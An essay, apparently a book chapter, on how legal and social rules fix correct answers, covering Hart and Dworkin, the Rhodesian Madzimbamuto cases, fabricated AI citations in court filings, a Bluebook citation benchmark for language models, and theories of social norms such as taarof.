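Hart's account requires officials to share their criteria. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, argued that judges often disagree about those criteria. One of his main examples in *Law's Empire* (1986) is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The will met all the requirements of the state's statute on wills, and the statute had no provision on heirs who commit murder. The majority held that Palmer could not inherit, because the court should read statutes in light of the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A dissenting judge thought the statute's plain terms settled the matter.

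The judges agreed about what Palmer had done and how the statute was worded, but disagreed about what makes a claim about the law true, which Dworkin calls the grounds of law. The second argument open to Mladić's defence similarly disputes the conditions for being a war criminal. If law were only what shared criteria identify, Dworkin argues, the judges would have had no law on this point to disagree about. Yet both sides wrote as if there were a right answer. He concludes that judges find the law by interpreting past legal decisions in their morally best light, and that officials' agreement on a test is not what makes something law.

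One reply, already in Hart's chapter, is that a rule of recognition can be settled at its centre and unsettled at its edges. English courts accept that Parliament cannot protect a statute from repeal by a later Parliament. It is less clear whether Parliament could require the Engineers' Union's consent for any bill on engineers' pay, and for any repeal of that requirement. Hart writes that there may be "no answer—only answers" to such a question until a court chooses one. The court may have had no clear authority to choose, and may acquire it only because people accept what it did. Hart's phrase for this is "all that succeeds is success". Judges can settle such doubts because most of the other rules, including the ones that make them judges, are not in doubt.

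The disagreement can also become too serious for a court to settle. In South Africa in the 1950s, the ordinary courts struck down measures that the legislature believed it had the power to pass. The legislature created a special appeal court, which reversed those judgments, and the ordinary courts then declared the special court's judgments void. In Hart's view, officials no longer shared a single rule on this question, though most legal business went on as before. The two sides stopped overruling each other when the government decided it was unwise to keep using the special court to get its way.

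Hart's reply explains the disagreement better than it explains how judges talk about it. If the law was unsettled in *Riggs*, both sides were making law while claiming to find it. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who defends Hart, accepts this and says that judges in such cases are either mistaken about what they are doing or not quite candid. He adds that these disputes are a tiny share of all legal questions, most of which never reach a court because the answer is plain.

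Another reply is that a rule of recognition can include moral principles. *Criteria of Validity* (2024) recounts that Hart, in a posthumous postscript, denied ever meaning recognition to be only a test of where a rule came from. Judges who all accept that a punishment must not be cruel share a criterion, even if they disagree about whether flogging is cruel. This reply accounts for many moral disputes in court, but it fits *Riggs* badly, because the dissenting judge seems to have rejected the use of the principle the majority relied on.

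Dworkin's objection is strong for cases like *Riggs*, and I don't expect either reply to satisfy someone who thinks such cases have right answers. It does little to undermine the chain of legal validity from the Oxfordshire by-law to Parliament. An answer key therefore works for grading answers about the by-law, but for a case like *Riggs*, before the court has ruled, a grader would do better to mark how well an answer sets out the competing arguments.

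### How Rhodesia's rule of recognition changed

A rule of recognition can also change altogether, as Hart describes happening when a colony becomes independent. At first the colony's courts treat Acts of the Westminster Parliament as the highest law. Later they stop, and the local constitution, which may still be a British statute word for word, now has its force because local officials accept it.

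In Southern Rhodesia the change was hostile, and the judges had to rule on it while it was happening. On 6 November 1965 the colony's Minister of Justice, Desmond Lardner-Burke, lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial under emergency powers. Five days later Ian Smith's government declared independence and issued its own constitution. Britain dismissed the ministers and removed the local legislature's power to make laws through an Act and an Order in Council. The lawful state of emergency expired on 4 February 1966, but Smith's government renewed it under the new constitution and kept Madzimbamuto in prison. His wife went to court, arguing that a government with no lawful power could not lawfully detain him.

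The first two judges held that the 1965 constitution and the government were both unlawful, but they upheld the detention because the country had no other effective government and would otherwise fall into chaos. On appeal, the Chief Justice, Sir Hugh Beadle, held that the government was in effective control but not yet established firmly enough to be lawful. Two of his colleagues thought it was already lawful, at least for internal purposes. In 1968 the case reached the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for British colonies, which ruled four to one that the detention was unlawful.

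Lord Reid, writing for the majority, accepted that a revolution can create a new legal order. Courts in Uganda and Pakistan had recognised constitutions that began this way, and he did not disagree with the results. But the new government of Uganda had no rival, while Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia and might succeed. Lord Pearce, who dissented, would have upheld acts needed for the ordinary running of the country.

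Hahlo's *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* describes what followed in *R. v. Ndhlovu*. Several people facing criminal charges in Rhodesia relied on the Privy Council's judgment to argue that all the government's acts were invalid. The Rhodesian appeal judges answered that the 1965 constitution was now the only valid one and that the Privy Council's judgment did not bind them. According to a note in the published report of the Privy Council case, they reasoned that they could either resign or carry on, and that they could carry on only by treating the government as lawful.

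The judges presented this as a finding about the facts, and it partly was, since the government had been in control for almost three years. But a rule of recognition consists in what officials accept, and the judges were officials, so they also helped to end the old constitution by announcing that it had gone. No single judge could have ended it alone. Fieldsend, one of the five who heard Madzimbamuto's appeal, had denied that a court created by a constitution could recognise any government except the one appointed under it. He later resigned, and the legal system continued to operate.

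The question whether Rhodesia's government was lawful in late 1968 therefore has more than one correct answer. It was lawful by the rule that Rhodesian courts were using, but not by English law. Hart, who had anticipated this kind of case, wrote that there may be two legal systems as a matter of fact even though there is only one under English law. The two claims do not contradict each other, he argued, because only the first is a claim about fact. In *Adams v. Adams*, which *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* discusses, an English court refused to recognise a divorce granted by a Rhodesian judge whom the Smith government had appointed, so a couple could be divorced in Rhodesia and still married in England.

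### Precedents that no court had decided

In a Georgia divorce case, a judge accepted something as law that did not meet the criteria. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which a court allows when someone cannot find the other party after a diligent search, and he obtained a final judgment in July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in 2023 to reopen the case, saying he had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order.

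Watkins (2025) gave the Georgia Court of Appeals' judgment in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Shahid had pointed out the two invented cases, but Lynch's brief did not respond to this point. Of the brief's own 15 case citations, seven were to invented cases and four were to real cases unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. Lynch cited one of the invented cases, *Johnson v. Johnson*, to support a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal, though Georgia's courts had ruled out such awards for more than thirty years. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. It suspected that AI had produced the citations but said it could only speculate, and it did not determine who or what had put the invented cases into the order.

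The trial judge's acceptance did not turn the invented cases into precedents. Under Georgia's criteria, a case is a precedent only if a court decided it, and no court had decided these. The judge had accepted the right rule but was wrong about two cases, like the Albanians with their forged dollars. Every judge in Georgia could have made the same mistake without changing the status of the two cases. If Georgia's Supreme Court had adopted the proposition they were cited for, the new decision, not the invented cases, would have made it law. If judges had kept treating the cases as binding after learning they were invented, they would have been using a different rule of recognition.

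The order was different because a real court had issued it. While it stood, the divorce case stayed closed, and Shahid had to appeal to reopen it. She argued that the order was "void on its face". Watkins quotes a Georgia statute under which a void judgment is a nullity, but the appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing, rather than declaring that the order had never had any effect. The divorce decree remained in place until that hearing.

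The appeal also shows how far courts treat a ruling as evidence that it is correct. Because there was no transcript of the trial court's hearing, an appeal court would normally presume that the trial judge had followed the law. Shahid rebutted the presumption by showing that the cited cases did not exist. Anyone with access to the law reports could have checked this, and the result did not depend on what the judge or Lynch believed. Checking can take some care, however. One of the two references for *Miller v. Miller*, an invented case in the brief, led to a real decision about a different Miller, in a criminal appeal.

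### How common invented citations have become

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) combines its authors' own search with other public data and reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number still growing each year. The count includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem, so the true total is probably higher. We also can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants now write with AI.

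Researchers gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate of invented citations was around 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from late 2025. Later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so even a low rate can leave a reader with a lot to check.

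Whether a cited case exists is the easiest thing to check, but a citation can also give the wrong page, misquote the judge or attribute to a real case something that the court never held, as four of Lynch's did. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 short passages, many with errors of these kinds, and had models look for the errors using search tools. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors overall but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55 percent, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. Some failures came from a lack of access to case texts and page numbers, which people without a subscription to a commercial legal database often can't get either.

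## Citation formats set by a published rulebook

The correct way to write a legal citation is a matter of convention, although whether the cited case exists depends on what a court did. American lawyers write "545 U.S. 469" for a case that starts on page 469 of volume 545 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. They could have put the page number first. The order hardly matters as long as readers know which number is which, so in this respect a citation format is like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Unlike that rule, which takes one sentence to state, the rules of American legal citation fill a book.

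*The Bluebook: A Uniform System of Citation* is edited by students at four academic law journals, who publish a new edition about every five years. The first edition, from 1926, had 26 pages, and the twenty-second, from May 2025, has about 390. In *The Bluebook: An Insider's Perspective*, Craighead (2026) describes working on the latest edition as its lead editor. Some of its rules are arbitrary even for citation rules. The four journals could not agree on whether to list Palestine in a table of abbreviations for countries and regions, so they redesigned the table to include only places that have an abbreviation. After new editors at one journal changed its position, all four agreed to add Palestine, but they kept the redesign "for essentially no reason", as Craighead puts it. Anyone abbreviating a country's name can still look up the correct answer in the table.

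The four journals have no power over courts, so a court has to adopt the Bluebook before its rules apply there. Florida's rules of appellate procedure require citations to follow the latest edition (Gunder, 2026, *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule Is Flawed*). This is a short version of Hart's chain from the Oxfordshire by-law. A citation in a Florida appeal is correct because it follows the Bluebook, and the Bluebook is the standard because a Florida court rule makes it so. Since the court rule refers to the latest edition, the correct form of some citations in Florida changed in May 2025 without anyone in Florida deciding to change it. The standard also doesn't depend on people liking the book. Richard Posner, a well-known federal appeals judge, quoted a dying man's words from *Heart of Darkness*, "The horror! The horror!", in his review of an earlier edition.

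### One citation, part by part

Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, use a Supreme Court case from 2005 as an example. Its full title is "Susette Kelo, et al., Petitioners v. City of New London, et al.", and the correct citation is *Kelo v. City of New London*, 545 U.S. 469 (2005). A writer gets from one to the other like this:

| Part of the citation | What the writer starts with | What the writer does |
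|---|---|---|
| *Kelo v. City of New London* | The full title | Drops the first name, "Petitioners" and both uses of "et al." |
| 545 | The volume number | Puts it before the name of the series |
| U.S. | *United States Reports* | Uses the set abbreviation |
| 469 | The page where the case starts | Puts it after the name of the series |
| (2005) | The court and the year | Gives only the year, because "U.S." already identifies the court |

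Writers add a page number when they rely on a particular passage, and they have to say so if a higher court later reversed a decision they cite. An introductory word such as "see", which lawyers call a signal, shows how the source supports the claim. The rules also cover typeface, so book titles go in small capitals in a law review but not in a brief. When "e.g." follows another signal, the comma before it is italic and the comma after it is not.

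A published rulebook specifies where the commas in a citation go, which nobody could work out from the purpose of citations. A grader can therefore check a citation character by character without judging whether it is good.

### Testing language models against the Bluebook

In April 2025 a lawyer at Latham & Watkins asked a chatbot to format a citation for a court filing. She gave it the correct title, year and link, but it returned a wrong title and wrong authors, and she filed the result. To find out how often models make such errors, Dahl and Martínez assembled 2,058 queries that supply all the information a correct answer needs. Of these, 914 ask for a complete citation and 1,144 ask for one missing part, such as an abbreviation. About half the queries come from exercises in two legal-writing textbooks and test the format for briefs and other documents that practising lawyers write. The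 others come from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review* and test the format for academic articles. All follow the twenty-first edition of the *Bluebook*, which the 2025 edition has replaced.

A program compared each answer with the answer key by exact string matching. It ignored stray spaces, final full stops and the difference between curly and straight quotation marks, but a missing italic made the whole answer wrong. The models could mark italics and small capitals with tags instead of displaying them. The overall score uses only the 914 complete citations and weights cases, legislation and other sources by how often each appears in a sample of 5,322 *Harvard Law Review* citations.

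On average, the six models produced a fully correct citation 42.6 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest score, at 22.7 percent, and Claude Opus 5 the highest, at 51.3 percent. All six did worse on the law-review format:

| Model | Practitioner format | Law-review format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.6% | 34.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.9% | 30.0% |
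| Kimi K3 | 63.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.5% | 16.0% |
| Average | 57.7% | 27.5% |

Typeface accounts for many of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol got 76 percent of basic case citations right in the practitioner format and none in the law-review format, which looks more like one repeated mistake than many separate ones. When Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface, the six models' average accuracy on basic case citations across both formats rose from 53 to 72 percent. Accuracy also varied widely by type of source. The models got 71.5 percent of shortened case citations right, but only 18.1 percent of citations to court filings and 6.6 percent of citations to statutes in electronic databases, which must state how current the database is.

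Some mistakes would mislead a reader. One model dropped "on other grounds" from a note that a higher court had reversed a decision, which made the court seem to have rejected the point the writer was citing. Another invented a volume and page for an unpublished Mississippi case. Dahl and Martínez say that errors this serious are rare and that readers could often still identify the source. A grader who cared only about finding the source would therefore give much higher marks, but exact matching is the right test of whether a citation follows the Bluebook.

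Grading against a key works less well for signals, where the models scored 36.4 percent. Choosing between "see" and another signal requires judging how well the source supports the claim. Experienced writers sometimes disagree about this, so an answer that differs from the key may be reasonable rather than wrong. The signal queries belong to the set with one missing part, so they did not affect the overall score.

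The main runs used the models' standard modes, without the extended reasoning that many models can produce before they answer. Dahl and Martínez tried reasoning on the full benchmark with only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 42.2 to 47.5 percent with a medium amount. Developers have since released stronger models. The scores therefore indicate how these six models perform when they answer quickly and without help, but they are a poor guide to the best that AI can now do.

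### Comparing a model with student editors

Law reviews choose many of their editors through competitions in which students correct citations. In summer 2025, Dahl and Martínez asked thirty leading law reviews to let an AI model take their exams, and five provided usable results. OpenAI's o3 took four of the exams and GPT-5 took the fifth, both with reasoning turned on. Two schools knew which answers were the model's when they graded them.

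| School | Applicants | Rank of last successful student | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 58 | 131 |
| 2 | 157 | 55 | 133 |
| 3 | 119 | 60 | 119 |
| 4 | 85 | 45 | 44 |
| 5 | Not available | 32 | Below 32 |

The model would have earned a place only at School 4, where its score was so low that the school would have required remedial training first. Its ranks support the claim that it did worse than almost every student who won a place. In their abstract, Dahl and Martínez describe it as far below the average candidate, but the ranks do not support this at School 1, where it finished ahead of more than half the applicants. It may have been worse at citations than its ranks suggest, because some exams gave marks for ordinary proofreading, which it did fairly well. The models in this experiment were older than the six in the benchmark.

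### Giving a model the rules, or a program that applies them

Students in these competitions may consult the Bluebook, so Dahl and Martínez also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the relevant pages with each query. Its score rose from 42.2 to 63.1 percent. They call this improvement modest. That seems harsh for a gain of about half, but the model still got more than a third of the citations wrong. On statutes in electronic databases, it scored 10.5 percent with and without the rules. Turning on reasoning as well helped only a little more.

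Scores were higher when an ordinary computer program did the formatting. The model identifies the type of source and copies details such as the full case name, volume and page into labelled fields, and the program then applies the Bluebook's rules to those fields. For the *Kelo* case, the model copies out the long title and the program shortens it. The average score of the six models rose to 75.0 percent, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had scored lowest when it did its own formatting, reached 77.0 percent, well above what any of the six had scored without the program.

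When Dahl and Martínez supplied the correct fields themselves, the program got every citation in the benchmark right. They had checked and adjusted it against those same citations, so its 98.2 percent accuracy on 228 new ones from the *Harvard Law Review* is better evidence of how well it works. Most of the remaining errors must come from models putting the wrong details into the fields. So for the kinds of source in the benchmark, the book's conditions for a correct citation are definite enough to write as code.

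### When expert practice and the book differ

Some of the *Harvard Law Review* footnotes in the answer key broke the Bluebook's rules, even though the journal is one of the four that publish the Bluebook and its trained editors check every footnote. Dahl and Martínez checked every answer in the key against the rules, including those from the textbooks, and corrected a small number. They then marked the models again using the original answers to see whether the corrections mattered.

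Correcting the answer key changed no model's score by more than 0.53 percentage points, but all six models scored slightly higher with the uncorrected key. Each model matched what the experts wrote, instead of what the rules required, on about ten more queries than the reverse. One possible reason is that models learn citation largely from documents written by lawyers, which include departures from the rulebook.

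A good case can be made for using the book as the answer key. The *Harvard Law Review*'s editors are trying to follow it, and if someone showed them the rule they had broken, they would presumably correct the footnote, which would make it a slip like the cricket scorer's 151. The queries were also requests for a citation suitable for a law review, not for an imitation of Harvard's, and other journals can consult the same text.

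The argument for grading against editors' practice instead of the rulebook is that editors sometimes know the rule and choose to depart from it. If Harvard's editors did this consistently, their journal would have a house rule, and the footnote would be correct under that rule. Dahl and Martínez say they were looking for "idiosyncrasies", which could include both slips and house rules. To tell them apart, a grader would need to know whether the same departure recurs and how the editors respond when someone points it out. For a few scattered corrections, the rulebook seems the better answer key.

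Some courts deliberately depart from the Bluebook. It cites the Indiana Code as "Ind. Code", but judges and lawyers in Indiana often write "I.C.", according to Access to Law's *Citations and Software*. Those in Idaho often use the same two letters for the Idaho Code. The US Supreme Court omits the full stops in "C.F.R.", the abbreviation for federal regulations, while most lower federal courts keep them. It would be odd to call the omission a mistake, because the Supreme Court has not adopted the Bluebook's rule for its own opinions.

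The correct format also depends on which manual applies. Military appeals courts have citation guides that often conflict with the Bluebook, as Global MJ Reform's *Red, White and Bluebook* (2025) notes. California's courts accept either the Bluebook or the state's own style manual, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. Some states have created their own formats for new decisions, which the Bluebook's Rule 10.3.3 tells writers to use. An answer key for legal citations therefore has to specify the court or journal as well as the edition.

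Even law reviews, which normally follow the Bluebook, have resisted it. The sixteenth edition changed the meaning of the signal "see" before a citation, and of using no signal. Gunder reports that in January 1997 the House of Representatives of the Association of American Law Schools passed a resolution condemning the changes and encouraging law reviews to keep using the previous edition's signals. Although the usual body had published the new rules in the usual way, the old meanings remained correct in a journal that took the association's advice.

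### Who gets to decide what lawyers write

The dispute over the phrase "(cleaned up)" shows how the Bluebook's editors and its users influence each other. Legal quotations often contain brackets, ellipses and quotation marks inside quotation marks. In 2017 Jack Metzler suggested that lawyers remove this clutter and add "(cleaned up)" to show they had done so. The Bluebook's editors ignored the idea in the 2020 edition, but judges adopted it. Duane Morris' *More Cleaning Up to Do* estimates that between 10,000 and 17,000 federal district court opinions have used the phrase, with examples from all 94 district courts. The US Supreme Court first used it in 2021, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *(Cleaned Up) Citations*, and the style guide of North Carolina's Supreme Court suggests that the justices consider using it.

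By the time of the 2025 edition, some of the Bluebook's editors thought they should give guidance on a phrase lawyers were already using. Others thought lawyers would and should stop using it if the Bluebook told them to. Craighead recounts that the editors compromised by allowing the practice in court documents but not in scholarship. One journal also refused to use Metzler's phrase, partly because of an unpleasant exchange with him, so the approved wording became "citation modified". The Arizona State Law Journal reports that a panel of the Arizona Court of Appeals used the new phrase in an opinion on 5 June 2025, weeks after the edition came out.

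Craighead still thinks many lawyers may ignore it. Most of them learn the Bluebook in their first year of law school and have little reason to study later editions, and courts rarely punish small errors of form. The editors know this, and they rejected a clearer way of referring back to articles in earlier footnotes largely because they feared scholars would keep using the old one. So although the editors can publish whatever rules they agree on, they often choose rules they expect people to follow. A brief with "cleaned up" in it breaks the Bluebook's rules, but the judge who reads it may still accept it.

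### A new rule for citing AI

The 2025 edition also contains the Bluebook's first rule for citing generative AI output, Rule 18.3. To cite text from a language model, a writer gives the name of the person who wrote the prompt, the model and its version, the exact prompt in quotation marks, and the date. The writer must also save a screenshot of the output as a PDF and state where it is stored. Separate parts of the rule cover search results and AI-generated images.

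Critics soon noticed that some of the examples break the rule. One has "Constitutional Confiscatory Takings" where the quoted prompt should be, and some include the name of the company that made the model while others omit it. Gunder argues that legal writers therefore cannot tell whether they are complying. Grading an AI's citations by exact match has the same problem, because the book supports more than one answer. Law reviews and teachers will have to choose a version, and if most choose the same one, it will become the correct form through practice.

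The format also suits a single short question better than the way lawyers use AI. Gunder imagines a lawyer who uploads a motion, asks for a draft reply, then requests several rounds of changes. The last prompt might only ask the model to capitalise "Court", and a citation of the entire exchange would be far too long. It could also reveal confidential information about the client. The confidentiality objection applies only if lawyers have to cite AI whenever they use it for research or drafting, and the rule does not specify when they must.

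Gunder thinks writers should cite AI output only as evidence of what a model produced, for instance to show that a chatbot recommended putting glue on pizza. Otherwise, Gunder considers AI a tool that needs no citation, just as professors do not cite their research assistants. LawNext's *New Bluebook Rule on Citing to AI Generates Criticism from Legal Scholars* (2025) quotes Susan Tanner, a law professor with a similar view. She thinks lawyers should nearly always check the sources that AI helped them find and cite those instead. In the rare cases where the output itself matters, she would add a note that the writer is not citing it for its accuracy.

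This seems the most sensible reading of Rule 18.3, and it makes the requirement to save a PDF easier to defend. The same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, so a reader needs a stored copy to check a quotation from a chatbot. But some judges already require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and Gunder worries that a judge might combine such an order with Rule 18.3 and demand full citations.

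The Bluebook's Rule 18.3 is a convention that an authority changed openly in response to AI. Its text and date are public, so a grader can tell which answers it applies to, and its critics know whom to ask for a revision. Courts can also decline to adopt it. Gunder suggests that judges should reconsider local rules that automatically adopt the Bluebook's current edition.

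## Etiquette and other unwritten rules

Taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, has no editors to set its rules, unlike the Bluebook, where a lawyer can look up where a comma goes. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether language models know such rules. Taarof also covers declining food before accepting it, pressing a gift on someone who refuses it, and playing down compliments. Persian speakers mostly learn it from years of practice and other people's reactions.

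The foreigner took the driver at his word and still gave the wrong reply. No legislature or committee made the rule he broke, so his reply must be wrong because of how Iranians think and behave. Theories of social norms differ on which thoughts and habits make it wrong.

### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow it. Her definition comes from *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Let R be a rule, such as insisting on paying, S a type of situation, such as a driver's offer of a free ride, and P a population, such as people living in Iran. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

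1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided they believe that enough people in P follow it and that enough people in P expect them to follow it too.

Bicchieri uses "empirical expectation" for a belief about what others do, and "normative expectation" for a belief about what others expect. Some people comply because they find the normative expectation reasonable, and some comply only if they think people might also punish or reward them.

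Social norms differ from habits because people follow them only if others do and expect them to. Someone who brushes her teeth every morning would carry on if everyone else stopped. But a passenger who insists on paying would lose his reason to if he learned that other passengers accepted free rides and that drivers were happy for them to. On Bicchieri's account, moral rules differ from social norms in the same way, because most people's refusal to kill doesn't depend on what their neighbours do.

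A norm can exist without anyone being seen to follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and expect a favour in return. An observer who only counted favours would have missed the norm of returning them, but the Ik would have had no need to hide their repairs if they had not known that norm.

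Social norms also differ from the conventions that Lewis described. A driver has no wish to be on the opposite side of the road from everyone else, but the passenger would save money by accepting the ride. Bicchieri illustrates this conflict with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who cares only about these payoffs does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and believes that others follow it and expect her to, ranks the outcomes differently:

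| Outcome | Selfish player's ranking | Norm follower's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| She defects, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| Both defect | Third | Second |
| She cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |

The norm follower always prefers to match the other player, so two norm followers are much like two drivers approaching each other. Lewis's drivers had a coordination problem before they had a convention, whereas here the norm creates the problem by changing what the players want. The change is easily reversed, because a norm follower who meets defectors may go back to defecting. In experiments with repeated games of this kind, cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

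Bicchieri first lists etiquette among the conventions, but later says that much of it has become a matter of social norms because breaches have come to carry a message. In an example she borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel, greeting an acquaintance in the street proves no particular esteem, but failing to greet him shows that you have none. The message can also depend on who commits the breach. In the thirteenth century, people would excuse a peasant who gnawed a bone and put it back in the common dish, but they would treat a nobleman who did so with contempt, because table manners had become a mark of his class.

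### Approval, disapproval and precedent

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give an account that relies more on what people do. They call anything that conveys approval or disapproval a sanction, whether it is gossip, a car horn or the loss of a job. They define behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions across a whole society encourages it. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. So insisting on paying is correct in Iran because people there generally approve of it and disapprove of passengers who don't insist, largely because others do the same.

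Leibo and colleagues model a person as something like a language model that continues patterns it has stored in memory. Their test for convention is a thought experiment. Suppose we could edit someone's memories so that everybody in them had answered the telephone with "duck duck duck" instead of "hello". If "hello" is only a convention for her, she would start saying "duck duck duck" too. In simplified notation, let *a* be the old greeting, *a′* the new one, *m* her real memories and *m′* the edited ones. Two things must then hold:

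p(a | m′) < p(a | m)

p(a | m′) < p(a′ | m′)

The old greeting becomes less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. We can measure the weight of precedent by the smallest share of her memories we would have to edit to make the new greeting likely. Adding a memory of someone frowning on an action also makes her less likely to do it, even if the frown was meant for somebody else. An Iranian child could learn the rule about taxis by hearing her aunt complain about a cousin who accepted a free ride.

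Leibo and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for rules that apply between strangers. What is appropriate between friends depends on their history. Two friends may, for example, take turns paying for dinner. A taxi driver who says the ride is free may mean it if the passenger is an old friend.

Some norms are explicit, meaning that people can state them as rules, and others are implicit. Most people can tell when someone is standing too close to them in conversation, but members of the same community will give different answers if you ask them what the proper distance is. The signs of disapproval are also conventional, so an outsider may not notice that she has broken a rule. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, didn't understand repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, so her hosts resorted to stronger ones.

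The two accounts agree about the taxi. Bicchieri's better explains why a particular passenger pays when he would rather not, while the account by Leibo and colleagues is easier to apply to rules that people follow without being able to state them. The accounts differ more clearly on rules that people follow but privately dislike.

### A rule that almost nobody likes

People sometimes share an opinion while each believes that the others disagree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In one of Bicchieri's examples, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone ought to. Each woman sees the others wearing veils, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and concludes that they expect her to wear one too. She may think she is the only one who objects, so she wears it, which gives the others the same misleading evidence about her.

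In a study in Oregon in the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. They may have been less willing in practice than they said, but if their answers were sincere, they badly misjudged one another.

Hardly anyone in the imagined community accepts the rule about veils, if accepting a rule means privately agreeing with it. Yet a woman who went out without a veil would be breaking a rule, and everyone who saw her would know it. Bicchieri's definition correctly counts the rule as a social norm, because it requires only that people believe, even falsely, that others expect them to comply. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether people voice disapproval. They may well do so, since people often criticise others to show that they belong to the group. But if every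 woman complied and nobody ever commented, there would be no pattern of approval and disapproval for anyone to reproduce, so the rule would not count as a norm.

Lawless (2025), in *Against acceptance theories of social norms*, rejects the view that a rule must be generally accepted to be a social norm. Defenders of this view can admit that a rule few people accept still shapes people's lives, but they don't call it a social norm. Lawless argues that this boundary is arbitrary, because we usually appeal to social norms to explain what people do or what they should do, and neither purpose gives us a reason to set accepted rules apart. Lawless proposes instead that a rule is a social norm as long as people cooperate with practices that represent it as valid, whether or not they accept it. Another article by Lawless, *Social Norms and Social Practices*, criticises theories that define norms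 by individuals' attitudes, with Bicchieri's as the main example.

Lawless's argument is convincing if accepting a rule means privately agreeing with it. It is less convincing if a community can also accept a rule by treating it in practice as the one that applies. The women in the example do accept the rule in that broader sense, and the remaining disagreement is partly about what "accept" means.

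Although the women are all wrong about one another's opinions, they all know what the rule requires. A researcher who asked each woman in private whether women should wear veils would mostly hear "no", and might conclude that there was no rule. She would learn more by asking what other people expect and how they would react to a woman without a veil. If she published the private answers, she might weaken the rule, because women who learned that their neighbours agreed with them would expect less disapproval.

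### Being correct and having a reason

A rule can be in force without giving everyone a good reason to follow it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot made this point about etiquette in 1972, and *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out her argument with long quotations. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense or don't care about etiquette at all. By contrast, we tell a traveller that she should catch a certain train because we believe she wants to go home, and we take back the "should" if it turns out that she doesn't.

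The rule about invitations applies unconditionally, but Foot denies that it has "any automatic reason-giving force". A man who says he has no reason to do "what's done" might be right. Foot was mainly arguing against Kant's view that moral requirements bind us whatever we want. If a rule of etiquette can be unconditional and still give someone no reason to comply, the unconditional wording of moral rules can't show that they give everyone a reason to comply. People who think morality is special can still accept her point about etiquette, because it doesn't depend on her conclusion about morality.

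Some philosophers think Foot takes etiquette too lightly. *Doing What's Done* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls her attitude "hard to get a handle on". It opens with a passage from P. G. Wodehouse, whose narrator is relieved that a "purely artificial code" stops a father from kicking a fellow house guest who kissed his daughter. Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, agrees with Foot that etiquette, like law and the rules of games, doesn't intrinsically provide reasons. But Woods argues that these standards have a distinctive authority because people collectively treat them as important for judging conduct and as permitting certain penalties.

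These replies are largely compatible with Foot's claim, which is only that a rule doesn't automatically give people reasons to follow it. The taxi passenger usually has plenty of reasons, since the driver needs the fare and the passenger probably doesn't want to offend him. A passenger who has lost his wallet may have good reason to accept the ride, but he would still break the rule by accepting at once. A woman in the imagined community may know exactly what the rule about veils requires and have excellent reasons to defy it.

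A grader needs to know what a score is meant to measure. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer an invitation written in the third person, and adds that she finds such formality silly and wants to sound relaxed. A first-person reply would suit her but break the rule that such invitations are answered in the third person. Separate marks for correctness and for usefulness to her would show this difference, which a single mark for quality would hide.

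### Testing language models on taarof

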